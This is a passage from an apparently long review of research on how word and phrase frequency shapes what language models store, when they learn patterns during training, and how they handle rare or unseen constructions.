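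With the broader probe, the encoder's score rose with frequency, the opposite of what we would expect if it stored frequent phrases as single units. The decoder's frequency effect disappeared. Houghton and colleagues attribute the decoder result to statistical suppression, in which two correlated predictors distort each other's estimates. When they left out predictability, the frequency estimate became negative (−0.09), but its 95% interval just included zero. The evidence that speech models store frequent phrases therefore comes mainly from one test of one component.

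### Storage or sensitivity to context?

A hidden state changes with its context even when a model stores nothing about the phrase. The hidden state of "up" after "pick" contains information about "pick", and at the final layer it determines the next-token prediction. If "up" has different likely continuations in "pick up" and "up the hill", its hidden states have to differ. The representation of almost every word in a transformer would therefore change with context, whereas Houghton and colleagues write that on a compositional account the representation of "up" should stay the same.

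Their better argument is that the score falls gradually as frequency rises. If the presence of a verb were enough to change "up", the change should be about as large in rare phrases as in common ones. The gradual fall rules out the simplest context effect, but common phrases differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Many of the most familiar, such as "give up" and "make up", are idioms, while "float up" and "crawl up" mean what their parts suggest. Pinker and Ullman's account would also allow a speaker to store "give up", so testing the disagreement would require regular phrases that differ in frequency but are otherwise similar.

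The broader probe only partly solves this problem. Its training examples include "up" without a meaning of its own, so it relies less on the preposition's meaning. But the hidden states still contain the meaning of the phrase, and the hidden state of an idiomatic "up" could differ from those of both kinds of training example.

The comparison with human listeners is also incomplete. People were fastest at medium frequencies, but the main regression fits a straight line, so it couldn't have detected such a pattern.

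The methods for studying split words could provide a more direct test. If a model stores "pick up" as a unit, information about "pick" might fade at "up", as information about "Star" does at "Wars". Researchers could also look for a feedforward update that represents the whole phrase, then check whether deleting it impairs the model's handling of the phrase but not of "pick" and "up" elsewhere. Houghton and colleagues ran neither test, so their result shows that frequent phrases change the model's representation of "up" more, but not that the model retrieves those phrases as units.

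### Splitting a hidden state into word and class

*Everyone Was Right* looks for a different sign of storage. For example, "walk" can be a noun or a verb. If a model represents "walk" as a verb by combining its representation of "walk" with its representation of verbs, subtracting those two parts should leave nothing. Anything that remains is specific to the combination.

For each word i in each grammatical class c, Houghton and colleagues averaged the hidden states over many sentences and split the average as follows:

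M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall mean, α is the word part, β is the class part and γ is the word-by-class part. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, 1 for "run" as a noun and 3 for "run" as a verb. The overall mean is 4.5. "Walk" averages 2.5 above the mean, and verbs average 1.5 above it. Adding both to the mean gives 8.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the word-by-class part is 0.5.

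The researchers applied this to 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They used six models, three trained on BabyLM and three from the Pythia family. To prevent random noise from looking like a word-by-class part, they split the sentences into two halves and counted only what both halves had in common. At the deepest layer, the parts had these shares:

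| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Word-by-class | 10–24% | 5–9% |

These figures are shares of the variation between averages. In individual hidden states, the word-by-class part accounts for only 2–8% of the variation, and the particular context accounts for 56–72%.

The word and class parts hardly overlap. Removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the word part intact, so a model can represent "verb" almost independently of which verb it is. The word-by-class part overlaps more with the other two, so it doesn't have a set of dimensions to itself. Between 11% and 24% of it lies in their space for nouns and verbs, and between 7% and 18% for subjects and objects, whereas random directions would give at most about 6% and 4%, respectively.

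The researchers then removed the shared class direction and trained probes to distinguish the two uses of each word. In the largest models, the probes' accuracy was 0.90 and 0.94 when distinguishing nouns from verbs, and 0.80 and 0.84 when distinguishing subjects from objects, where chance is 0.5. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the word-by-class part contains information about class beyond what all words share.

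Context also complicates this conclusion, because some of the probes' accuracy may come from neighbouring words. "Walk" often follows "the" as a noun and "to" as a verb, and its hidden state retains traces of the preceding word. The researchers tried to predict the word-by-class part from the preceding token's hidden state and could account for only 8–21% of it, which is good evidence that this part isn't simply carried over from the context. But that check applies to averages, while the probes used individual hidden states from which the researchers hadn't removed the context.

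A network can also develop a word-by-class part when nothing in the language is irregular. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. In some of these languages, the effects of word and class added up, with nothing specific to any combination. Networks with a ReLU still showed a detectable word-by-class part in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. Networks without a nonlinear step can't form one from such a language. The part's median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, so this effect alone probably doesn't explain the much larger shares in language models.

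This supports the view that regular forms can have their own representations, but Bybee and Goldberg's claim is about frequent forms, and the experiment didn't vary frequency. It also excluded rare words by requiring every word to occur at least ten times in each class in about 706,000 words of text. The results therefore can't show whether the word-by-class part grows as a combination becomes more common.

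### When frequent meanings stay irregular

*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) varied frequency directly, though with much simpler networks, in a simulation of how an artificial language changes as one generation teaches it to the next. Each meaning and each signal is a string of 16 ones and zeros. A pupil learns from a small sample of its tutor's language, guesses the rest and then teaches the next pupil. The language starts out arbitrary. It counts as compositional if each part of a signal consistently expresses one part of the meaning.

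When all meanings were equally frequent, the language became almost perfectly compositional within about 20 generations. When frequencies followed Zipf's law, it still became compositional overall, but the most frequent meanings took longer and stayed less regular. De Ponte and colleagues compare these meanings to the verb "to be", whose forms "am", "were" and "are" follow no common pattern. A pupil sees a common meaning often enough to memorise its signal, but the signal for a rare meaning survives only if the pupil can work it out from the rest of the language.

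The pattern reversed when the researchers applied the unequal frequencies to small parts of each meaning (one, two or four digits) rather than to whole meanings. The most frequent meanings were then combinations of frequent parts, and their signals were the most compositional. In a third design, some positions in the string were far more likely than others to contain a one. Pupils failed to reproduce their tutors' signals, and no stable language formed.

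The reversal matters for interpreting counts of phrases such as "go up". A phrase can be common because people use it as a unit, or because both of its words are common and so often appear together. In the simulation, these two kinds of frequency had opposite effects. The predictability measure in the "up" experiment adjusts for how common the verb is, but it gave the less consistent results.

The simulation also measures only whether a signal is irregular, so a network could memorise a perfectly regular signal as a unit and still get the highest score for compositionality. Pinker and Ullman's account differs from Bybee and Goldberg's on exactly this kind of regular phrase.

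## Does frequency decide what a model learns first?

Researchers study the order in which a model learns by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A model might learn frequent patterns earlier, learn them better, or represent them more compactly. Only the last of these concerns compression, which here means using fewer dimensions.

### Why common words get most of the training signal

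At each training step, the program calculates how the average loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The simplest rule, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Since the loss is an average over the text, a word that makes up 5% of the text has a thousand times as much influence on the loss as one that makes up 0.005%.

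Kunstner and Bach worked out the consequences for the full bigram table, in which every word has its own row of next-word predictions. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the error in the row for word k by

1 − η·p_k

where η is the learning rate and p_k is the word's frequency. A higher learning rate would help rare words, but the most common word sets a limit. If η exceeds 2/p₁, each correction to that word's row overshoots so far that the error grows. Kunstner and Bach use 1/p₁, which corrects the most common word's row in a single step. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, halving the error then takes 7 steps for the word at rank 10, 69 at rank 100 and 693 at rank 1,000.

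How quickly the total loss falls depends on the Zipf exponent α. When α is above 1 and the vocabulary is large, the fraction of the removable loss that remains after t steps shrinks in proportion to

1 / t^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 2 the exponent 1 − 1/α is 1/2, so halving the loss takes four times as many steps. At α = 1.2 it is 1/6, and halving the loss takes 64 times as many. At α = 1 it reaches zero and the formula breaks down, because the number of steps now depends on the size of the vocabulary. Getting the loss down to a fraction ε takes on the order of d^(1−ε) steps for d words, which is almost proportional to d when ε is small. Adding up the errors word by word for a vocabulary of 32,000 gives these figures:

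| Removable loss eliminated | Steps at α = 1 | Steps at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 1 |
| 90% | 3,750 | 15 |
| 99% | 23,000 | 1,450 |

Measured exponents for real text are about 0.94, which is close to the slow case, so the formula with 1 − 1/α doesn't apply to ordinary word frequencies. Kunstner and Bach also trained the table on web text with various vocabulary sizes, and the number of steps grew roughly as they predicted for α = 1.

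### What the optimiser changes

Most language models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner and Bach analyse a simpler substitute, sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. A rare word's gradient may be a thousand times smaller than a common word's, but its weights move just as far. If all words have similarly shaped distributions over what comes next, their rows improve at the same rate, regardless of how common the words are.

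With sign descent, the number of steps grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. For 32,000 words at α = 1, the large-vocabulary approximation gives about 200 steps to remove 90% of the loss, compared with 3,750 for gradient descent. However, once a weight reaches its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across it, so a longer run needs a smaller step size. Sign descent also loses its advantage when α is well above 1, because it still needs more steps for a larger vocabulary, while gradient descent doesn't.

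Frequency can still have some effect under Adam in real training, because each step uses a small batch, whereas the calculation uses the entire text at every step. If a rare token doesn't occur in a batch, that batch provides no gradient for its input embedding. Rescaling can make each update larger, but the rare token still gets fewer updates.

### Single words first, then pairs

Transformers seem to learn word frequencies before they learn how words combine. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated texts that kept only some of the statistics of Pythia's training text. In the simplest version, they drew every token at random according to its overall frequency. In the next, each token depended only on the one before it, and two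 more versions used sequences of three and four tokens.

They then measured each checkpoint's loss on these texts. A model that has learned only word frequencies should predict the first kind of text about as well as possible. Its loss on that text should rise once it learns to predict words as parts of sentences, because the random text contains no sentences.

The loss on single-word text reached its lowest point first, then the loss on word-pair text. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until about step 1,000. The loss on three-token text levelled off at a similar stage but didn't rise. Different random starting weights made little difference.

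After step 1,000, the loss on the first two kinds of text fell again. Late in training, Pythia-12B's predictions improved as it read further into an artificial text, which suggests that it was working out the text's statistics from the text itself. The loss could therefore have fallen without the models going back to relying on word frequencies. Belrose and colleagues call the evidence for this correlational.

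The experiment shows learning in order of complexity, which isn't quite the same as order of frequency. The two are hard to separate because a combination can never be more common than its parts. "Of the" can't occur more often than "of", so a model would tend to learn "of" first whether it learned strictly by frequency or strictly by complexity.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of units called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. In their account, a model either has a quantum or lacks it entirely, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first. If the frequency of use follows a power law, the total loss falls smoothly even though the model acquires each quantum suddenly.

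Suppose that the skill at rank k is useful for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k², or 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Predicting each token requires one skill, and the loss on that token is 1 bit until the model learns the skill and zero afterward. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and the first skill takes 100 steps, the second takes 400 and the third 900. The model starts learning all the skills at once, so it has four of them after 1,600 steps.

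| Skills learned | Steps | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39% |
| 2 | 400 | 24% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 13% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 25,600 | 3.7% |

In the later rows, the loss roughly halves when the number of steps quadruples. Kunstner and Bach's formula gives the same rate for α = 2, even though every word's error shrinks gradually in their model. The shape of the loss curve therefore can't show whether a model learns in jumps.

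To see the jumps directly, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common tasks, while the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly. They trained the networks with Adam, and its rescaling didn't eliminate the effect of frequency. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common task would appear about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

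The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared skill. One group consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. They expected group size to decline with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.08, based on how Pythia's loss falls with model size. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

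The loss on most individual tokens didn't fall in a single sudden drop either, but at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta help to predict the same token. That makes the theory hard to refute, since a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. They acknowledge that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

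The predicted timing is also doubtful. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the loss falls as quickly with training steps as with model size. Under Michaud and colleagues' assumptions, each additional skill would then take about the same number of steps, however rare it is.

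### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but some skills depend on others. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from four families on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a combined task to turn it into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

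The models learned tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. (The paper counts 45 pairs of models, although nine models form only 36.) Copying came first, followed by many simple string operations, then extracting facts from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Models mostly learned combined tasks after their components. The agreement between models disappeared when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score, so it depends on how one measures when a model has learned a task.

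Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't count how often each skill is useful in the training text, so frequency could still explain much of this order. A component skill is useful wherever the combined skill is, and usually elsewhere too, so it is at least as frequent. But the order was similar across model families, including Crystal, which trained on a mixture with a lot of code, and Amber, which trained mostly on ordinary language. Many skills must differ in frequency between those two mixtures, which counts against a simple frequency account.

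Copying also shows that a skill's frequency can be very different from that of the words it applies to. A model can practise copying on any repeated word, including rare names, so the skill may be common even when each word it copies is rare.

### When does a word's embedding settle?

Researchers can compare frequency and the timing of learning more directly for individual words. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined input embeddings at 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B.

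Papadimitriou and Prince used representational similarity analysis to compare embeddings between checkpoints. For a chosen group of words, they calculated the distance between every pair of embeddings at one checkpoint and at the final checkpoint, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A value of 1 means the pairs have the same order from closest to furthest apart, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Comparing the embeddings directly would be misleading, because they could all rotate together without changing how the words relate to each other.

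Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100. The most frequent group approached its final arrangement much faster than even the second group, and less frequent groups took longer still. But when they plotted progress against the expected number of times the model had seen the words, the pattern reversed. Each occurrence changed a rarer word more, and rarer words settled after fewer occurrences. In the bigram table with gradient descent, every word would make the same progress per occurrence. Adam's rescaling could account for the difference, but they didn't compare optimisers.

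Only the 100 most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting positions. After training, the distances between less frequent words still correlated with their distances before training. The experiment covered only words among the 1,000 most common in English, so the trace may well be stronger in rare words.

Function words such as "the" and "of" also settled earlier than words with more specific meanings, such as "cat". Papadimitriou and Prince say they can't tell whether this is due to frequency or grammatical role, because function words are usually also the most frequent. Comparing rare function words, such as "notwithstanding", with equally rare nouns could help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

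Other properties of the vocabulary developed at different times. The distances between embeddings came to match human judgements of similarity within about 10,000 steps, and their match with grammatical categories peaked after about 15% of Pythia's training. Words with similar frequency ranks became increasingly likely to lie close together until the end of training. After step 20,000, the pairs of words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The plural is one of the most common patterns in English, so a model can learn a frequent pattern early and still take most of its training to extend it to rare words.

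### Following features through training

A sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model can't show when its features appeared, and training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce features that are hard to match across checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden states of many checkpoints at once. For each token, the checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, but each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist at a checkpoint, training the crosscoder shrinks its direction there to almost zero. The length of the direction at each checkpoint therefore shows when the feature forms and how strong it becomes.

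Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features, such as those that respond to one particular token, existed before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when most features also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions.

The loss on Belrose and colleagues' random texts stopped rising at about the same point in training. This timing suggests that the models first learn simple word statistics and then start building more complex features, although both results come from Pythia models. Ge and colleagues relate the change to an initial fitting phase followed by a compression phase, which is a separate claim about how training changes hidden states.

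Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features help a model continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. This order fits earlier research showing that the mechanism behind induction relies on information about previous tokens. An induction feature also works for names that are rare in training, because the model has learned the repetition rather than the name.

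To test whether complex features generally form later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the training step at which a feature was strongest, so they account for only about 10% of the variation in that step. They also found that some features formed abruptly while others built up gradually.

Ge and colleagues didn't compare timing with frequency. Crosscoders probably share sparse autoencoders' bias against rare features, so they may miss some rare features that form early. The length of a feature's direction also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) addresses this by comparing checkpoints in groups of three and estimating when each feature starts to affect performance on a task. It found that some features emerged during training, some persisted and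 others disappeared.

### Earlier, better or more compact?

The evidence suggests that models tend to learn frequent words earlier, but not that they learn everything strictly in order of frequency. The optimiser, the difficulty of a pattern and its dependence on other skills can all affect when a model learns it. None of the experiments on full-size language models changed a pattern's frequency while keeping its complexity the same.

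A model can learn frequent words first and still learn rarer words about as well in the end. In Kunstner and Bach's table with 32,000 words, the row for the 100th most common word has practically no error left after 3,750 steps, while the row for the 10,000th still has 69% of its original error. After 100,000 steps, the rarer word's error is also below 0.01%.

A lasting difference needs another cause, such as too little training or too little width. In the narrow model that Enoch and Dohmatob studied, frequent words keep their advantage even with the best possible weights. In real models, the embeddings of less frequent words keep traces of their random starting positions, which suggests that training hasn't finished adjusting them. But Papadimitriou and Prince didn't test whether this makes the models worse at predicting or using those words.

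There is even less evidence that learning a pattern early leads to a more compact representation. Every token's embedding has the same number of dimensions, however early it settles, and the length of a crosscoder direction measures a feature's strength, not how much space it takes up. The linear maps that appear when a fact's co-occurrences exceed a certain number are more relevant to compactness, but their link to frequency is also only a correlation.

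## How do models handle rare and unseen patterns?

A model can compress its training text by storing frequent strings or by learning rules that cover many strings. Rare cases help distinguish the two strategies. A singular subject takes a singular verb whether the verb is the common "is" or the rare "combats", and reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether or not the result makes sense. A system that had only stored frequent patterns should fail on rare ones, while one that had learned the rule should do equally well on both. Trained models do worse on rare patterns but don't fail completely.

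### Agreement with rare verbs

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, an older Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, on the agreement rule. They trained it from scratch on English Wikipedia so they could count how often each subject and verb had occurred in the same sentence. In each test sentence, they hid the verb and checked whether BERT scored the correct form ("adds") higher than the wrong one ("add").

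Some test sentences were natural, and others combined random nouns and verbs, as in "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", where the subject is the only clue to the verb's form. The table compares BERT's error rates with those of a simple memoriser that picks whichever form occurred more often with the subject.

| | Natural, pair seen in training | Natural, pair unseen | Nonsense, pair seen | Nonsense, pair unseen |
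|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

In the nonsense sentences, BERT does almost as well on unseen pairs as on seen ones, while the memoriser has to guess on unseen pairs. BERT must therefore have learned something more general than a list of pairs. The gap is wider on natural sentences, perhaps partly because rarer words are more likely to form unseen pairs. Both words in each unseen pair had occurred in training, so only the pairing was new.

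The frequency of the verb itself mattered much more. In nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats".

To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put a set number back and trained a new BERT for each setting. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of examples of each rose from 1 to 10,000. Keeping one form's count fixed while making the other more common increased errors on the first form.

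They also trained a probe to tell singular verbs from plural ones and applied it to the 60 verbs in each model. This comes close to the controlled experiment that research on linear maps for facts has lacked. The probe often failed on rare verbs. Its errors and those of a second probe, for the subject's number, together roughly accounted for BERT's errors. The model apparently followed the rule but represented the rare verb's number poorly. It needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb, although one can be enough in principle, since "All of the dogs dax" shows that "dax" is plural. The probes measured how accurately the models represented number, not how many dimensions they used for it.

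When BERT made errors because a competing form was more common, the reason was different. The probe could still identify the rarer form's number, but BERT gave a higher probability to the common form. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether BERT had learned the rule and overrode it, or lacked a general rule in these cases.

### Ciphers and reversed lists

Models also do better when the correct answer is a common one, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them simple manipulations of text. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but both follow the same procedure.

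The researchers varied the frequency of the task, the probability of the correct answer and the probability of the input. GPT-4's accuracy depended on all three:

| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
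| Encoding in a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

In one example, the coded message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it correctly when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right number of letters, but the rest is fluent and mostly made up.

A system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations about text would make this kind of mistake. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong answer is 100 times as likely to occur in English text. Combining these odds gives 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If the system decoded every letter with certainty, its expectations about English could not change the result.

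McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems before answering. Its cipher accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38.

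The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On five pairs of tasks, each with a common and a rare version, o1 scored about equally well on both versions. The gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For instance, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

o1 sometimes generated more tokens for the rarer version of a task even when its accuracy was nearly the same. For acronyms, it scored 100% when it used the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second, but it generated far more tokens before answering in the second case. It also used more tokens for the rarer cipher. The other three pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in token use.

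McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model generates each reasoning step as text, so the steps may drift towards probable wording, and the model may also be more likely to produce reasoning that leads to a probable answer. The researchers propose using ordinary program code for such steps, because code doesn't depend on probability. The percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gaps on tasks this simple. But near-perfect accuracy alone wouldn't prove that the effect had gone, as the acronym results show.

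### The order of paired words

More recent tests of frequency use binomials, which are pairs such as "radio and television" or "men and women". Both orders are grammatical, but one is usually more common. People also have general ordering preferences, such as putting the shorter word first. According to Houghton and colleagues, Emily Morgan and Roger Levy showed in 2016 that people rely on these general preferences for rare pairs and on their experience with the particular pair for frequent ones.

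A model that generalised in the same way would fall back on general preferences when a pair was rare. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025) investigated whether large language models do this in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*. Houghton and colleagues later cited the result, in their work on verb phrases, as evidence that an individual item's frequency affects models even in tasks where people show general preferences.

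*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 600 word pairs in eight languages. Models from several families reliably favoured the order that was more common in collections of text, but they were less consistent in matching how strongly people prefer it. For example, writers might use the more common order 95% of the time for one pair and 60% for another. A model that gives that order a probability of 80% for both pairs favours the right order, but too weakly for the first pair and too strongly for the second.

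The strength of the preference could nevertheless be read from the models' hidden states, most clearly in the middle and later layers. When the researchers moved the hidden states along the direction they had found, the models' ordering preferences changed. Tikhomirova and Wulff's direction for word frequency has not been tested this way, so *Behavioral and Representational Evidence* provides better evidence that models use the frequency information they represent. This doesn't show that they store each pair, because a general preference for putting short words first would also produce the usual order in many cases.

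### Removing a construction from the training text

A stricter test is to remove every example of a pattern before training. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because "a" normally needs a singular noun. It is also rare, with 2,448 examples in a 100-million-word version of BabyLM, or about one in every 5,000 utterances.

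They trained small transformers on the full collection and others on a version without these sentences, adding extra copies of other sentences so that every model saw the same number of tokens. They then tested the models on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each had four faulty versions:

- "a five beautiful days", with the adjective and number swapped
- "beautiful five days", without the article
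- "a five days", without the adjective
- "a beautiful days", without the number

For each version, they calculated

score = (1 / length) × log [p(phrase given the preceding text) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

The division inside the brackets keeps a phrase from scoring highest just because its words are common. An answer counted as correct only if the proper phrase outscored all four faulty ones.

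Models trained on the full collection averaged about 70%, and those trained without any detected examples of the construction still scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent 50-50 guesses. However, all four involve the same well-formed phrase, which would score highest of the five phrases 20% of the time if the scores were in random order. The 47% score is well above this stricter baseline too. Predictors based only on counts of two-word or four-word sequences scored 0%.

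Another comparison makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation. The researchers replaced the real examples with an impossible order, as in "five beautiful a days", and trained new models on that text. These models scored about 43% on the real construction, which was missing from their training text, and 37% on the impossible order, which was in it. The rest of the English text evidently supported the real order more than the impossible one.

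The search could have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald also tested how much models could learn from a few hundred. They replaced 300 of the original examples with versions in an impossible word order and left the others in the text. This made the models hardly any better at the impossible order and hardly any worse at the real one, which suggests that undetected examples don't explain the 47%.

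### Which common patterns helped?

Misra and Mahowald next removed related patterns along with the construction itself, to see which ones the models had relied on:

| Also removed | Sentences affected | Effect on scores for the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few days" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| The same, plus sentences like "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
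| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |

Removing random text equal in size to the largest of these cuts had much less effect, so the drops weren't just due to losing data. "A few days" puts "a" before a plural noun, and "six months is" treats a plural measurement as a single quantity. Both are far more common than "a beautiful five days" and share part of its structure. "The beautiful five days" looks more similar but provides no evidence about the unusual use of "a", because "the" goes with plural nouns anyway.

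The last row involves a simpler regularity. In the original text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". The four-word counting model was also sensitive to this change, so the transformers may have partly learned local word order. But removing "a few days" lowered the transformers' scores without much affecting the counting model, so local word order can't be the whole explanation.

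These related patterns mattered less when the models had seen the construction itself. Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples of the construction into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of words in the open slots and one with more repetition. Models generally gave new phrases higher scores after training on the varied half, although varying only the numbers made little difference. Both halves contained the construction equally often, so frequency can't explain the result.

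The models also learned restrictions on which words fit. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil separately. The models gave such phrases low scores even when they were trained without any examples of the construction.

In Misra and Mahowald's experiment, language models handled a rare English construction by using common ones, and became worse at it when trained without them. A store of frequent strings couldn't do this, but the experiment doesn't show that frequency stopped mattering, because the frequent pattern can be more abstract than any particular phrase. The experiment tested only one construction, and only whether the models preferred the right form, not whether they could interpret it.

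Their paper also cites Patil and colleagues, who filtered training text in a similar way in 2024 and found signs of generalisation on standard grammar tests. Houghton and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from a 2020 paper by Haley, in which models failed to extend word endings to novel words, something children can do.

### Expressions invented for the test

Researchers can also avoid the effect of training frequency by making up an expression and explaining it in the prompt. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) invented ten idioms for *Dancing with Deer*, including "to wink at Pringles", meaning to take a brief, frivolous break from serious things. GPT-4o received a definition and one example of each idiom, then had to interpret it in an altered form, such as "I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." It interpreted all ten correctly, as people did.

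The second test combined two invented idioms in each question. "To dance with the deer" meant having a deep conversation, and "to drown the cables" meant disrupting communication. One question was whether people were likely to be dancing with different species of deer if the cables were dry. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to seven of the ten questions and o1 to six. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed GPT-4o's answers considerably.

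Bonial and colleagues conclude in their abstract that only human speakers can reason about such combinations. That claim is too strong, because the models succeeded most of the time. They call the study exploratory, and a difference of one question between two models means little. The scoring was also subjective. On the question about the deer, people and models chose some of the same multiple-choice answers, but the graders accepted only the people's because they judged the explanations rather than the choices.

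GPT-4o matched the majority human answer 58% of the time, while the three annotators matched it 80.6% of the time on average. The comparison favours the annotators because their own answers determined the majority. Bonial and colleagues attribute the gap to people's experience of things like wet cables and conversations, which a text-only model can't experience. They didn't test this explanation, and the questions may simply have been ambiguous and required more steps of reasoning.

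### Can behaviour show that a model has learned a rule?

A model's predictions can look like evidence of a general rule even when there isn't one. Jian and Manning (2026) tracked GPT-2 during training to see whether it learned about classes of verbs before individual verbs. Its predictions after verbs such as "give" and "sell" began to differ from those after motion verbs such as "go" and "walk". About 50 training steps later, its predictions for verbs within the same class began to differ too. They concluded that the model learned abstractions first. A program that only counted words showed the opposite order.

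Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced both orders with simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner keeps separate counts for 71 verbs and shares nothing between them. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of next word t as

p(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

V is the number of possible next words, here 1,000, and k controls how much probability the learner gives to unseen words. After the learner has seen the verb once, the word that followed it gets a probability of about 50% if k = 0.001. If k = 1, that word gets only 0.2%, twice as much as an unseen word.

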